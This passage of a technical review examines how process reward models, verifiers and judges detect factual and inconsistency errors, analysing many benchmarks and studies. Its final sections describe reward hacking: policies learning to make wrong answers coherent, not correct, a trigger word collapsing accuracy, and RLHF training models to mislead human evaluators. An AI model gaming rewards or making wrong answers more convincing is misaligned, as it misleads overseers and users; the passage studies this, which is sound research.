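A language model first checked whether each correct step could contain a given type of error. A step qualified for a factual inconsistency only if it stated a fact about the world that the solution had not mentioned earlier, such as the number of days in a week. Llama-3-70B then wrote a wrong version, following instructions and two worked examples for that type. For both factual types, the instructions called for plausible content consistent with the surrounding text. Li and colleagues started from 700 training solutions for each of the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, built sets of 12,000 examples, and trained a separate verifier for each type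 of error.

Li and colleagues compared these verifiers with a conventional process reward model, trained on fewer than 1,000 solutions with human-labeled steps, and with two general models that they only prompted, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, both now several generations old. They report that their verifiers beat the prompted models on the first four error types and lost to them on factual inconsistencies and fabrications. The F1 scores below, calculated from their precision and recall on injected errors, show a less clear difference.

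| Type of error | Separate trained verifiers | Conventional process reward model | GPT-3.5, prompted | Claude 3 Haiku, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Logical inconsistency | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Instruction inconsistency | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Calculation error | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Factual inconsistency | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
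| Fabrication | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The trained verifier and GPT-3.5 perform equally well on calculation errors. (Li and colleagues list the verifier's F1 as 0.398, which doesn't match its precision and recall.) The trained verifier scores between the two prompted models on factual inconsistencies. The gap is large only for fabrications.

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to their verifiers' smaller size and more limited world knowledge. That is plausible, because the verifiers' base models were Longformer, a small text encoder, and Llama-3-8B. But the prompted models were larger, had more world knowledge and had no training on these errors, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. Finding out whether a verifier learns to use facts from injected errors would require testing the same model before and after training.

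The prompted models may also need less outside knowledge to detect fabrications than their high scores suggest. The instructions for writing fabrications include examples such as an invented treaty on postal services and an invented survey of people's dreams. A sentence like that looks out of place in an algebra problem, whether or not the treaty or survey exists. However, a verifier trained on about 2,000 such steps reached only 0.61. If the prompted models could spot fabrications from the topic alone, the verifier should have learned to do so too, unless its base model was too weak.

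A second test used natural errors. Five specialists labeled errors in ChatGPT's solutions to MATH problems, with 50 solutions for each error type. The pattern was similar. The trained verifiers did better than the prompted models on context and logical inconsistencies, and Li and colleagues describe them as only slightly behind on factual inconsistencies and fabrications.

The conventional process reward model is closer in size to the separate verifiers. They beat it on all six types of error, by 0.07 on factual inconsistencies, 0.04 on fabrications and 0.06 to 0.10 on the other four. Training on injected errors may therefore have helped a little with facts too. However, the separate verifiers also had far more training examples, and the conventional model had never learned to tell one type of error from another.

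Each verifier may detect more than its own type of error. When Li and colleagues used all six together to choose among 64 solutions, accuracy was 93 per cent on GSM8K and 58 per cent on MATH. Leaving out the verifier for factual inconsistencies lowered both figures by three points, and so did leaving out the one for context inconsistencies. Problems in these benchmarks depend on few outside facts, so the "factual" verifier was probably catching other mistakes too.

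### Errors the model would make itself

Injected errors might prepare a verifier for natural ones if the two sets overlap enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* tests a related idea under unusually favourable conditions. The researchers trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, they replaced one to four correct steps, each with a wrong step, a remark admitting the mistake, and then the correct step. The models learned to produce the remark and the correction, but not the wrong step.

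To test error recognition, the researchers cut off a solution right after its first error and checked whether the model's next line flagged a mistake. Some errors were injected, and the others were natural errors from a copy of the same base model that had been trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
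| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The models did not always correct the errors they detected. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99 per cent of injected errors but only 40 per cent of natural ones, and it often repeated a mistake immediately after flagging it. Overall accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication and by about 10 points on Sudoku for two of the three models.

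On multiplication, the injected errors covered between 95.3 per cent (Qwen2.5) and 99.0 per cent (gemma-3) of the natural ones. The researchers didn't measure coverage on Sudoku, so the fall from 94 to 8 per cent there may partly reflect kinds of error missing from the training data. The fall from 83 to 20 per cent for gemma-3 on multiplication is better evidence, because coverage was almost complete.

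One possible explanation is that the models checked each step by recomputing it. Suppose a model tends to carry an extra digit when it adds 9,872 and 86,380, and gets 106,252 instead of 96,252. If the injected answer is 96,257, the model flags it because it differs from the model's own result, even though that result is also wrong. If the injected answer is 106,252, the model accepts it because it matches. Such a model would catch almost any random error but miss the errors it was likely to make itself.

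Training can correct this only if the injected errors include the model's habitual mistakes often enough. In about 70 per cent of Qwen2.5's faulty solutions, the injection program had a more than 15 per cent chance of producing the exact error the model had made. For gemma-3, this was true of only about 30 per cent. Recognition also fell much less for Qwen2.5. Two models are too few to establish the connection, but the results suggest that an error should be common in the training data, since one or two examples may not be enough.

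This experiment tested self-correction, and a separate verifier need not share the policy's tendencies, although one built from the same base model may well share them. The result is discouraging because every multiplication error could be found from the prompt and the rules of arithmetic. If training on injected errors doesn't reliably teach a model to find natural errors even in multiplication, consistency checking itself may not transfer. The results for FormalRx-8B also suggest this, since this separate verifier did far worse on natural errors than on injected ones, although its base model had a similar gap.

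The choice of benchmark therefore affects how good a process reward model looks. The errors in ProcessBench are natural, because language models wrote its solutions. *PRMBench* (2025) tests finer distinctions using injected errors, on 6,216 problems with 83,456 labeled steps. It found significant weaknesses in the 25 models tested, including both trained process reward models and general models prompted to act as critics.

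A verifier can improve both at detecting injected errors and at choosing among a policy's own steps. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) presents PathFinder-PRM, which checks separately for mathematical errors and consistency errors before it scores a step. It reached 67.7 on PRMBench, where the errors are injected, compared with 65.5 for the best earlier model. A policy also scored 1.5 points higher when PathFinder-PRM guided its choice of steps than when the strongest rival did. The gain may have carried over to the policy's steps because much of the training data came from model-written solutions. Both error categories cover errors that can be found from the prompt and the solution, and neither covers false facts.

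### Coherent mistakes by stronger models

Natural errors also change as models improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. The problems covered mathematics, college-level knowledge in many subjects, and reasoning in ordinary language. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning before judging a solution correct or incorrect.

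Stronger models fail on harder problems, which could by itself make their errors harder to find. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues kept only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, and used one wrong solution per model for each. The errors of stronger models were still much harder to detect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all verifiers had the same difficulty, and it appeared in all three subject areas. Two verifiers trained to reason at length before answering also did worse on the errors of stronger models, though the decline was less steep.

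In one example, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick odd primes or both pick 2, so the answer is 26/36. Llama-3.1-8B stated that a 2 and an odd prime make an odd sum, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction and worked out the correct answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, and its later steps followed from that omission. Qwen2.5-72B left out the same case in its own check and accepted the solution.

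So the verifier could solve this problem, but it accepted a wrong solution that didn't contradict itself. The omission was still an inconsistency error, since a reader can find it by adding 2 and 2. An equally consistent solution that started from a false fact would show even fewer signs of error. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* calls coherent reasoning with factual errors "reasoning hallucination" and describes it as harder to detect than ordinary hallucination.

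Coherence may not be the only reason. The verifier may be prone to the same errors as stronger models, as Kim and colleagues' results on shared errors suggest. Some answer keys may also be faulty, in which case a strong model's correct solution is counted as an error, and a verifier that accepts it is counted as having missed one. Zhou and colleagues' choice of problems controls for difficulty but not for faulty keys.

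Zhou and colleagues also found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. GPT-4o, for example, rejected a correct probability of 1/3 because it had worked out 1/5. This method differs from searching for contradictions within a solution, and on a factual question it could track the truth if the verifier recalls the right answer. When the verifier gets the answer wrong, it rejects correct solutions. If a question has three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one, it rejects every correct solution and about half of the wrong ones, those that chose the other wrong option. Its balanced accuracy is then 25 per cent, worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason verifiers fell below 50 per cent on the hardest problems in ordinary-language reasoning.

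A better verifier doesn't always help much. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the solutions, GPT-4o was only slightly more useful as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most of the errors. Filtering worked much better when weaker models wrote the solutions. On fairly easy mathematical problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o removed the solutions it judged wrong, the gap was 2.5 points.

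### Law, biology and medicine

If process reward models learned to compare steps with stored facts, some of that skill should carry over to subjects where facts matter more. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several mathematical process reward models on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 fields. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions to each question. The researchers compared an ordinary majority vote with one that weighted each solution by the score of its lowest-scoring step.

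| Field | Accuracy of ordinary vote | Change with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | Change with Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +4.8 points | +1.7 points |
| Physics | 58.5% | +2.9 points | +3.3 points |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +2.0 points | +1.5 points |
| Biology | 75.4% | +0.3 points | 0.0 points |
| Law | 35.9% | +0.4 points | +1.3 points |
| History | 49.2% | +0.2 points | +0.7 points |

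The reward models helped in physics and chemistry, where many solutions contain calculations, but hardly at all in biology or history. Each field had at most 150 questions, so a gain of 0.3 points amounts to less than one question.

This is what we would expect if the verifiers mainly check calculations and whether the steps agree with each other. It doesn't prove that they lack or ignore the relevant facts. A verifier trained on equations may give erratic scores to a paragraph about contract law, even if the model has learned the law, because the paragraph is unlike the text it was trained to score.

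Zeng and colleagues then trained a process reward model, VersaPRM, on solutions from all 14 fields. In law, it improved on the ordinary vote by 7.9 points, compared with 1.3 points for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM. Its training data contained errors that Llama-3.1-8B made naturally while writing about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions. The larger Llama-3.1-70B looked for the first bad step in each solution and found one in about 47,000 of them.

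The researchers gave the labeling model the correct answer with each solution, which supplied the outside knowledge. This seems to have helped. When they checked a small sample by hand, they agreed with 83 per cent of the labels on solutions the model had labeled correct and 70 per cent on those it had labeled flawed. After they removed the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the model's instructions, agreement fell to 7 and 62 per cent respectively. Because they removed both at once, the drop can't be attributed to the missing answer alone.

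Zeng and colleagues also had a language model inject particular kinds of error into correct steps. Adding these examples to the training data did not significantly improve the verifier. It may already have learned from the natural errors most of what it could learn from the injected ones.

The gain in law shows that training in a field can help a verifier in that field, but not what the verifier learned. It may have learned to draw on legal knowledge already in its weights, or to recognize the mistakes Llama-3.1-8B tends to make in law, because that model wrote the solutions for both training and testing. Comparing the verifier's performance on facts it knows and facts it doesn't, in solutions by an unrelated model, would help to separate these explanations.

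General-purpose models can catch many errors in specialist subjects without any training of this kind. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects correct and flawed solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Some of the flaws occurred naturally, including all those in the answers to medical exam questions. Others came from experts or from models told to introduce an error.

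On 222 of the medical answers, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, scored an F1 of 0.94 at separating correct from flawed solutions, while a single clinician scored 0.55. It also identified the expert-confirmed error in 80 per cent of the flawed answers, compared with 34 per cent for the clinician. However, one clinician is a weak baseline, and on a separate set about surgery, where the models judged individual sentences, a majority vote of three clinicians scored 0.94, the same as the best model.

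These results make it hard to argue that verifiers in general can find only internal contradictions, but they don't show how o3 found the errors. The exam questions came from a dataset published in 2021, and a model that remembers an answer can reject a solution because its final answer is wrong, without finding the flaw in its reasoning. GPT-4o's results fit that pattern. On expert-written flaws in graduate-level science, it was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at deciding whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the error.

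The programming data include a harder test, in which every argument gives the right verdict on a program but for a wrong reason, so a verifier can't find the error by checking the conclusion. The best model identified the error in 40 per cent of cases and human experts in 26 per cent. Recchia and colleagues note that the experts often disagreed, so some cases may have no single right answer. But after examining the failures, they also suggest that models find flaws more easily when the final answer is wrong.

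Giving a model the correct solution seems to help it find errors in science problems. On the graduate-level questions, the best model identified the first error in 69 per cent of flawed solutions. When o3 also received the correct solution, its account of the first error matched the experts' in 79 per cent. For problems about mathematical and scientific theorems, the figures were 87 and 91 per cent. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The annotations describe each flaw but don't record whether a careful reader could find it from the text alone, so the scores can't be divided between inconsistency errors and outside-knowledge errors.

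## Evidence from reward models and judges on factual errors

Li and colleagues' verifiers did poorly on factual inconsistencies, but those errors were all in mathematical solutions. General-purpose reward models score answers on subjects such as cricket, cooking and history, where a coherent response can still be wrong. Developers also use *judges*, general language models prompted to grade or compare responses. In the tests below, neither reward models nor judges received evidence for checking claims, so they could rely only on the text and the knowledge in their weights.

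### Natural and induced errors

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a set of items on factual accuracy. Each item has a question, usually from a real user, and four responses, only one of which is accurate. A scorer gets the item right if it ranks the accurate response highest, so choosing at random would get 25 per cent of items right.

One question asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. In one wrong response, Test batsmen get a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. In another, each team plays at least four innings in a Test, when the maximum is two. A reader who knows nothing about cricket might suspect the bonus but would have no reason to doubt the number of innings.

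The wrong responses came from two sources. Some were natural errors by models that had simply answered the question. Others were induced, because the model had an instruction to make subtle factual mistakes. This isn't quite error injection, since the model writes a whole new response instead of editing a correct one, but it has a similar purpose. Malik and colleagues count 213 items with natural errors and 269 with induced ones. (These add up to 482, though they give the size of the set as 475.)

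Reward models scored lowest on items where all the wrong responses were natural. Malik and colleagues infer that reward models are good at detecting induced errors, but they don't report how large the difference was. A model told to make mistakes may make more obvious ones, or several in one response. The instruction may also leave artefacts in the wording, mostly in the wrong responses, because the accurate response probably came from a model answering normally.

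Malik and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.85 between scores on different versions of the set. These versions appear to differ in whether the four responses came from a random mix of models or all from the same one, which would not conflict with the finding that natural errors are harder. Even a high correlation between scores on natural and induced errors would only mean that the same reward models did relatively well on both. For example, if every reward model scored exactly 20 points lower on natural errors, the correlation would be perfect.

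The published scores combine induced and natural errors. Natural items make up 44 per cent of the set, so assuming that all of a scorer's mistakes were on those items gives a lower limit for its accuracy on natural errors.

| Scorer | Type | Factuality accuracy | Lowest possible accuracy on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, from Qwen2.5-72B | Judge | 87.2% | 71% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.6% | 65% |
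| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 82.7% | 61% |
| Malik and colleagues' own, from Llama-3.1-70B | Reward model | 81.3% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 75.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 67.4% | 26% |

These results are from 2025, and Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini models have since had successors. Most of the lower limits are still well above 25 per cent. With four responses, the earlier formula gives a perfect consistency checker an accuracy of (1 + *q* + *q*² + *q*³)/4, where *q* is again the share of wrong responses with an inconsistency. The checker would need a *q* of about 0.89 to reach 84.6 per cent, and about 0.72 to reach even 65 per cent. Such high values seem unlikely for answers to ordinary questions, so the better scorers probably use more than consistency.

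That need not be factual knowledge. Scorers may instead be responding to confident wording, familiar-sounding claims or traces of the instruction to make mistakes. A preference for strong models' writing can't explain much of the result. It could help a scorer when the four responses come from different models, because the accurate one may more often come from a strong model, but Malik and colleagues found no clear difference in difficulty when all four came from the same model.

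### Facts that two judges agree on

Language models, rather than people, determined the correct answer for each factuality item. GPT-4o labeled the responses accurate or inaccurate, and Malik and colleagues used those labels to assemble the sets of four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set. The researchers discarded about 30 per cent of the items because the two models disagreed, and spot-checked examples to see whether the procedure was working.

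Requiring agreement removes many bad labels, but it also tends to remove questions about facts the judges lack. Suppose both judges have the relevant fact for 60 of 100 items. For the other 40, neither does, and each picks one of the four responses at random. They will agree on about 10 of those 40, so the filter keeps 70 items, and the share about facts the judges lack falls from 40 to 14 per cent. In about 7 or 8 of those 10, the judges have agreed on a wrong response, which the benchmark then treats as correct.

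Other figures would also produce the 30 per cent, so the example shows only the direction of the effect. Judges also disagree for reasons other than ignorance, such as when two responses are almost equally accurate. But real judges share misconceptions, as Kim and colleagues found for models in general, and a shared misconception always passes the filter.

The labels on natural errors are probably less reliable than those on induced errors, because they rest only on the verdict of two judges. For an induced error, the model was also told to make mistakes, which is extra evidence that the label is right. Some of the extra difficulty of the natural items may therefore come from wrong labels, which lower the score of even a perfect scorer.

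### An audit of the labels

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks using the answers of 114 models. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions together. In the version they used, a model of ability θ agrees with an item's label with probability

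*c* + (*d* − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

Here *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the probability changes with ability, *c* is the probability for very weak models and *d* is the probability for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. They flagged the item if *d* = 0 fitted better, because that means stronger models agree with the label less often than weaker ones do.

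Researchers flagged 37 of the 380 factuality items they analysed from RewardBench 2, about 10 per cent, as possibly mislabelled. They checked the 20 with the strongest signal by hand and judged about half to be real mislabels. Because these 20 were the most suspicious items, the rate among them can't be applied to the other 360. The real mislabels also include responses that declined to answer or broke a requested format, which are not factual errors.

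One of the 20 prompts asks for a detailed comparison of a personal digital assistant from 1985 with one from 1988. The response labeled accurate describes two Psion Organisers but gives them the wrong processor and invents other specifications. A response labeled inaccurate gives correct specifications, but for machines from 1984, 1986 and 1987. Land and Bikel call the choice between them subjective. Whichever is better, labeling invented specifications accurate is the kind of mistake to expect when judges have to rely on memory for obscure facts.

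The audit has a similar limitation, because it depends on stronger models being right more often. If all the strong models make the same factual error as the label, agreement with the label rises with model ability and the item looks sound. If the label is correct but the strong models share an error, the audit flags the correct label. If no model has learned the fact, their choices may show no trend.

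Land and Bikel acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong label from a right one that strong models reject. It flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, whose answers two independent experts had confirmed. They treat these six as false alarms, but Ding warns of ambiguous or mislabeled GPQA questions, so some of the six may be real errors. Replacing the experts' answers with the strong models' consensus would have changed all six.

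The audit also casts doubt on Skywork-Reward-V2's score of 84.6 per cent, one of the highest. On flagged items from the preference benchmarks, the model agreed with the apparently wrong label 78 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for other reward models. It may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel can't tell which, because the training data are not public. If the same rates held for the 37 flagged factuality items, agreeing with those labels would have added about 4 points to its score. Overlap with the benchmark could also have raised its score on correctly labeled items by an amount the audit can't measure.

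Land and Bikel also conclude that reward models specialise in stylistic preference over factual knowledge. The six reward models scored above their own average on benchmarks of preferences and below it on multiple-choice questions labelled factual in the audit. But two of the three benchmarks in the second group, GSM8K and MATH, test mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about how well reward models judge facts such as who won a war or where a city is.

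### Changing one fact

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, is closer to the propagated injections described earlier. For its chat section, GPT-4o answered a question and then inserted a factual error into the answer, guided by 23 worked examples. In one example, the knee's two cruciate ligaments become three, with a "middle cruciate ligament" added to the list. The number still matches the list, so a reader has to know anatomy to find the error.

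Human annotators checked that the original response was correct and that the altered one contained an error. According to the text, 183 of 519 candidate prompts passed, but the published table lists 129. Human checking has an advantage over agreement between two judges because an annotator with a reference work can keep an example whose error most models would miss.

GPT-4o also rewrote every response in three styles: a short summary, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings and other formatting. This removes some injection artefacts and lets researchers test whether a reward model prefers a false response when its style is more attractive.

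One reward model's scores for two versions of an explanation of Schrödinger's cat are an example of the problem. The correct version says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, while the false one says that it illustrates entanglement.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, short | 4.48 |
| False, short | 4.47 |
| False, with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

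Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.01 gives the correct version a predicted 50.2 per cent chance of being the better one. The extra clause raised the reward by 0.19, far more than correcting the physics did. The reward model may have lacked the information about which term was right, or it may have encoded it but given it almost no weight. Either way, a policy trained on these rewards would gain more by adding the clause than by fixing the error.

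On the whole chat section, the 20 best models overall scored between 55.8 and 78.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Nemotron-340B-Reward, with 340 billion parameters, scored 71.2 per cent, and a Skywork model with 8 billion scored 69.5. With so few prompts, that difference could easily be due to chance. If stored knowledge were the main limit, the much larger model would probably have a clearer lead.

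Length is part of the explanation. The detailed false responses averaged 406 tokens (pieces of words) and the detailed correct ones 351, so a reward model that favoured longer responses would score worse even when both had the same style. The best chat score came from SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model used as a scorer. Across all subjects, it did better when the false response had the more elaborate style (69.4 per cent) than when the correct one did (57.5 per cent). This reverses the usual pattern and suggests that it favoured plainer or shorter responses, which would have helped it here whether or not it could detect the factual errors.

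The hardest comparisons pair a short correct response with a detailed false one. Liu and colleagues found that the Skywork model with the best overall average scored 46.6 per cent on such pairs across all subjects, and they attribute results like this to bias towards style. Land and Bikel's later audit complicates that explanation for the chat section, where they flagged 32 per cent of the hard pairs, compared with 13 to 15 per cent of the others. In one flagged pair, the user asks for a program, and the rejected response contains working code. The "correct" response only restates the task in a sentence, because shortening the original removed the content that made it useful. A model that prefers the code in this pair is not failing to tell true from false.

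### Corrupted answers in Korean

Reward models and judges might do worse on topics where they know fewer facts. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* with questions about Korean culture. They wrote 90 instructions, collected responses from 31 models and had people score each response from 1 to 5. In the main test, a judge had to choose between a response that scored above 3 and one that scored 2 or less.

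Most large models did well on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 89.1 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 87.8 per cent. A model's score on RewardBench, an English-language benchmark for reward models, predicted its accuracy better than its scores on Korean benchmarks did. Son and colleagues suggest that much of the skill of evaluating text does not depend on the language.

Son and colleagues then tested the models on responses that people had corrupted by adding false information or misrepresenting Korean culture. The models failed to detect and penalise these errors. The researchers conclude that such models may not be reliable fact-checkers in unfamiliar languages and cultures.

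The responses in the main test had clearly different ratings and came from different models, ranging from 1.3 billion to over 100 billion parameters, so a judge could often identify the better one from its fluency, completeness or relevance to the question. In the other test, a corrupted response can keep all of those qualities, so the judge has to notice the false claim. High agreement with human ratings is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will treat a well-written falsehood.

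The failure doesn't show whether the judges lacked the facts or didn't use them. Models from 2024 may well have learned some of these details, and current models have probably learned more.

### Facts a scorer knows but may not use

The reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves offer some evidence on this question. They trained several base models on each of two collections of preference data and on both combined. Reward models with the same base start with the same stored facts, so any difference in their factuality scores must come from the later training.

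| Base model | Factuality after Tulu data | Factuality after Skywork data | Factuality after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 74.3% | 62.9% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.4% | 62.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1% | 60.6% | 74.7% |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 79.6% | Not reported | 80.8% |

The choice of data changed the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model's score by 11 points, while moving to the 70-billion-parameter version with the same Tulu data added only 5. Facts learned from the preference pairs can't easily explain the 11 points, since the benchmark's questions were new. Training on the Tulu data more probably led the reward models to give more weight to something they could already detect.

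That something could be a conflict with stored facts, as the optimistic view of hard negatives predicts, but there are other possible explanations. GPT-4o chose the preferred responses in the Tulu data and also supplied the first labels for the benchmark, so reward models trained on its choices may have learned its opinions about what sounds accurate, including some mistaken ones. The Tulu collection is also larger, with 270,000 pairs compared with 80,000. It includes responses by a Tulu model, and other Tulu models wrote some of the benchmark's responses. As with the legal questions in Zeng and colleagues' work, a reward model may have learned to recognise the typical mistakes of particular writers.

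A judge can also score a false response higher even when it could probably identify the error. One item in the original RewardBench asks about business etiquette in Japan. The preferred response is a list of 13 points, one of which says that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings. GPT-4 had rated this response above a brief, more accurate one. It could very likely have identified the claim as false if asked directly, but apparently no one tested this. Land and Bikel attribute the rating to a preference for longer answers. The example comes from their list of flagged items, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

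A scorer may detect a factual error but give more weight to something else. In one RewardBench 2 item, the user wanted ten flashcards on bioinformatics. The response labeled accurate ignored the requested format, while another followed it but described two well-known tools incorrectly. Every general model in the audit disagreed with the label. The models' instructions listed following the user's request before accuracy, so the models may have detected the errors and still preferred the flashcards. A single overall score doesn't show whether a model missed the errors or gave them less weight, so a developer who wants a factuality reward would have to ask about accuracy separately.

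These experiments suggest that scorers track truth to a limited extent when they know the relevant facts. Consistency checking is unlikely to explain how well the better scorers do on RewardBench 2, and changing the training data can greatly alter their factuality scores. But scorers can still give more weight to length, format or completeness than to a fact they know, and wording may explain part of their success on induced errors.

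The benchmarks provide much less evidence about facts that a scorer doesn't know. Filtering by agreement between GPT-4o and Claude removed many of the relevant items from RewardBench 2, and neither *RM-Bench* nor the Korean test records which facts each scorer knew. A scorer could get a high average on any of them while guessing on every unfamiliar claim. The RewardBench 2 data could support the earlier test comparing known with unknown facts, because Malik and colleagues know the base model of each reward model they trained.

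## What happens when a model is trained against a consistency checker

A benchmark tests a scorer on a fixed set of responses. When the score is used as a reward, training shifts the policy toward higher-scoring responses, and errors that the scorer misses can become more common.

### A hundred responses

Suppose a policy writes 100 responses, of which 60 are right, 20 contain inconsistency errors and 20 contain outside-knowledge errors. A perfect consistency checker gives 1 to every response without an inconsistency and 0 to the rest. A developer who uses it as a filter discards the 20 responses that score 0, and 20 of the remaining 80 are wrong. The error rate falls from 40 to 25 per cent, but the checker can't detect any of the errors that are left.

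If the developer uses the checker as a training reward instead, the policy can reach the maximum reward in more than one way.

| | Right | Inconsistency errors | Outside-knowledge errors | Average reward | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.8 | 40% |
| After filtering | 60 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 25% |
| After training that corrects the inconsistent responses | 80 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 20% |
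| After training that only makes them coherent | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1 | 40% |

For example, a solution to a problem about pencils might begin "a gross is 120" and continue "144/12 = 12". The policy can remove the conflict by changing 120 to 144, or by keeping 120 and changing the division to 120/12 = 10. Either change raises the reward from 0 to 1.

If a share *h* of the 20 inconsistent responses become right and the rest become coherent errors, the error rate after training is 40 − 20*h* per cent. Training gives a lower error rate than filtering (25 per cent) only if *h* is above 0.75, although filtering also leaves 20 prompts without an answer. If training only hides the errors, the filter would also accept every response and could no longer reduce the error rate.

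### Verifier noise that the policy can change

Researchers often model a verifier's mistakes as noise. Let *r*\* be the true reward, 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. Let ρ₊ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and ρ₋ the false-negative rate, the share of right responses that it rejects. Then

E[observed reward | *r*\*] = ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)*r*\*.

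*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, explains that training should still improve the policy, only more slowly, as long as *J* = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ is positive. Common algorithms compare each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt, which cancels the constant ρ₊ and leaves the true reward multiplied by *J*.

Random mistakes can do little harm. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5 to 72 per cent on MATH-500 even with the rewards flipped for 40 per cent of questions, which makes *J* 0.2. It reached 76 per cent without the flips. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30 per cent flipped.

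The checker in the example accepts all 60 right responses and half of the 40 wrong ones, so ρ₋ is 0, ρ₊ is 0.5 and *J* is 0.5. The noise model, which assumes that the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether a response is right, predicts steady progress at half strength. A consistency checker's mistakes also depend on coherence, because it accepts every coherent wrong response and rejects every incoherent one. Its false-positive rate is therefore the share *c* of wrong responses that are coherent, and *c* can change as the policy is trained.

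If the policy's accuracy is *a*, its average reward is *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*. Raising accuracy by one percentage point, with *c* fixed, adds 1 − *c* points to the reward, and raising *c* by one point, with accuracy fixed, adds 1 − *a*. At the start, with *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5, the gains are 0.5 and 0.4 points. If *c* reaches 0.9 with accuracy unchanged, another point of accuracy adds only 0.1, while another point of *c* still adds 0.4. When every wrong response is coherent (*c* = 1), *J* is zero and raising accuracy no longer increases the reward.

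A developer who knows the noise rates can try to correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with some success. Rearranging the noise model gives an estimate of the true reward, (observed reward − ρ₊)/*J*. In the example, an accepted response then gets 1 and a rejected one gets −1. Wrong responses now average 0, as they should, but each coherent wrong response still gets 1, the same as a right one. Gupta and Joshi report that a correction of this type failed, even with the true noise rates, when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes.

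They call a false positive *exploitable* if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In one experiment they describe, the trigger was the word "python", and arithmetic accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. Coherence should be an easy trigger to find, because a policy already writes coherently much of the time. Unlike "python", coherence is also a property of right answers, so rewarding it need not drive accuracy towards zero.

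### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments or a general one based on chatbot users' preferences. In the other, they trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to write programs and rewarded it when the programs passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code.

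Human evaluators then judged the output. They had three minutes per question, with access to the story, and ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. The false-positive rates below cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | False-positive rate before training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
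| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
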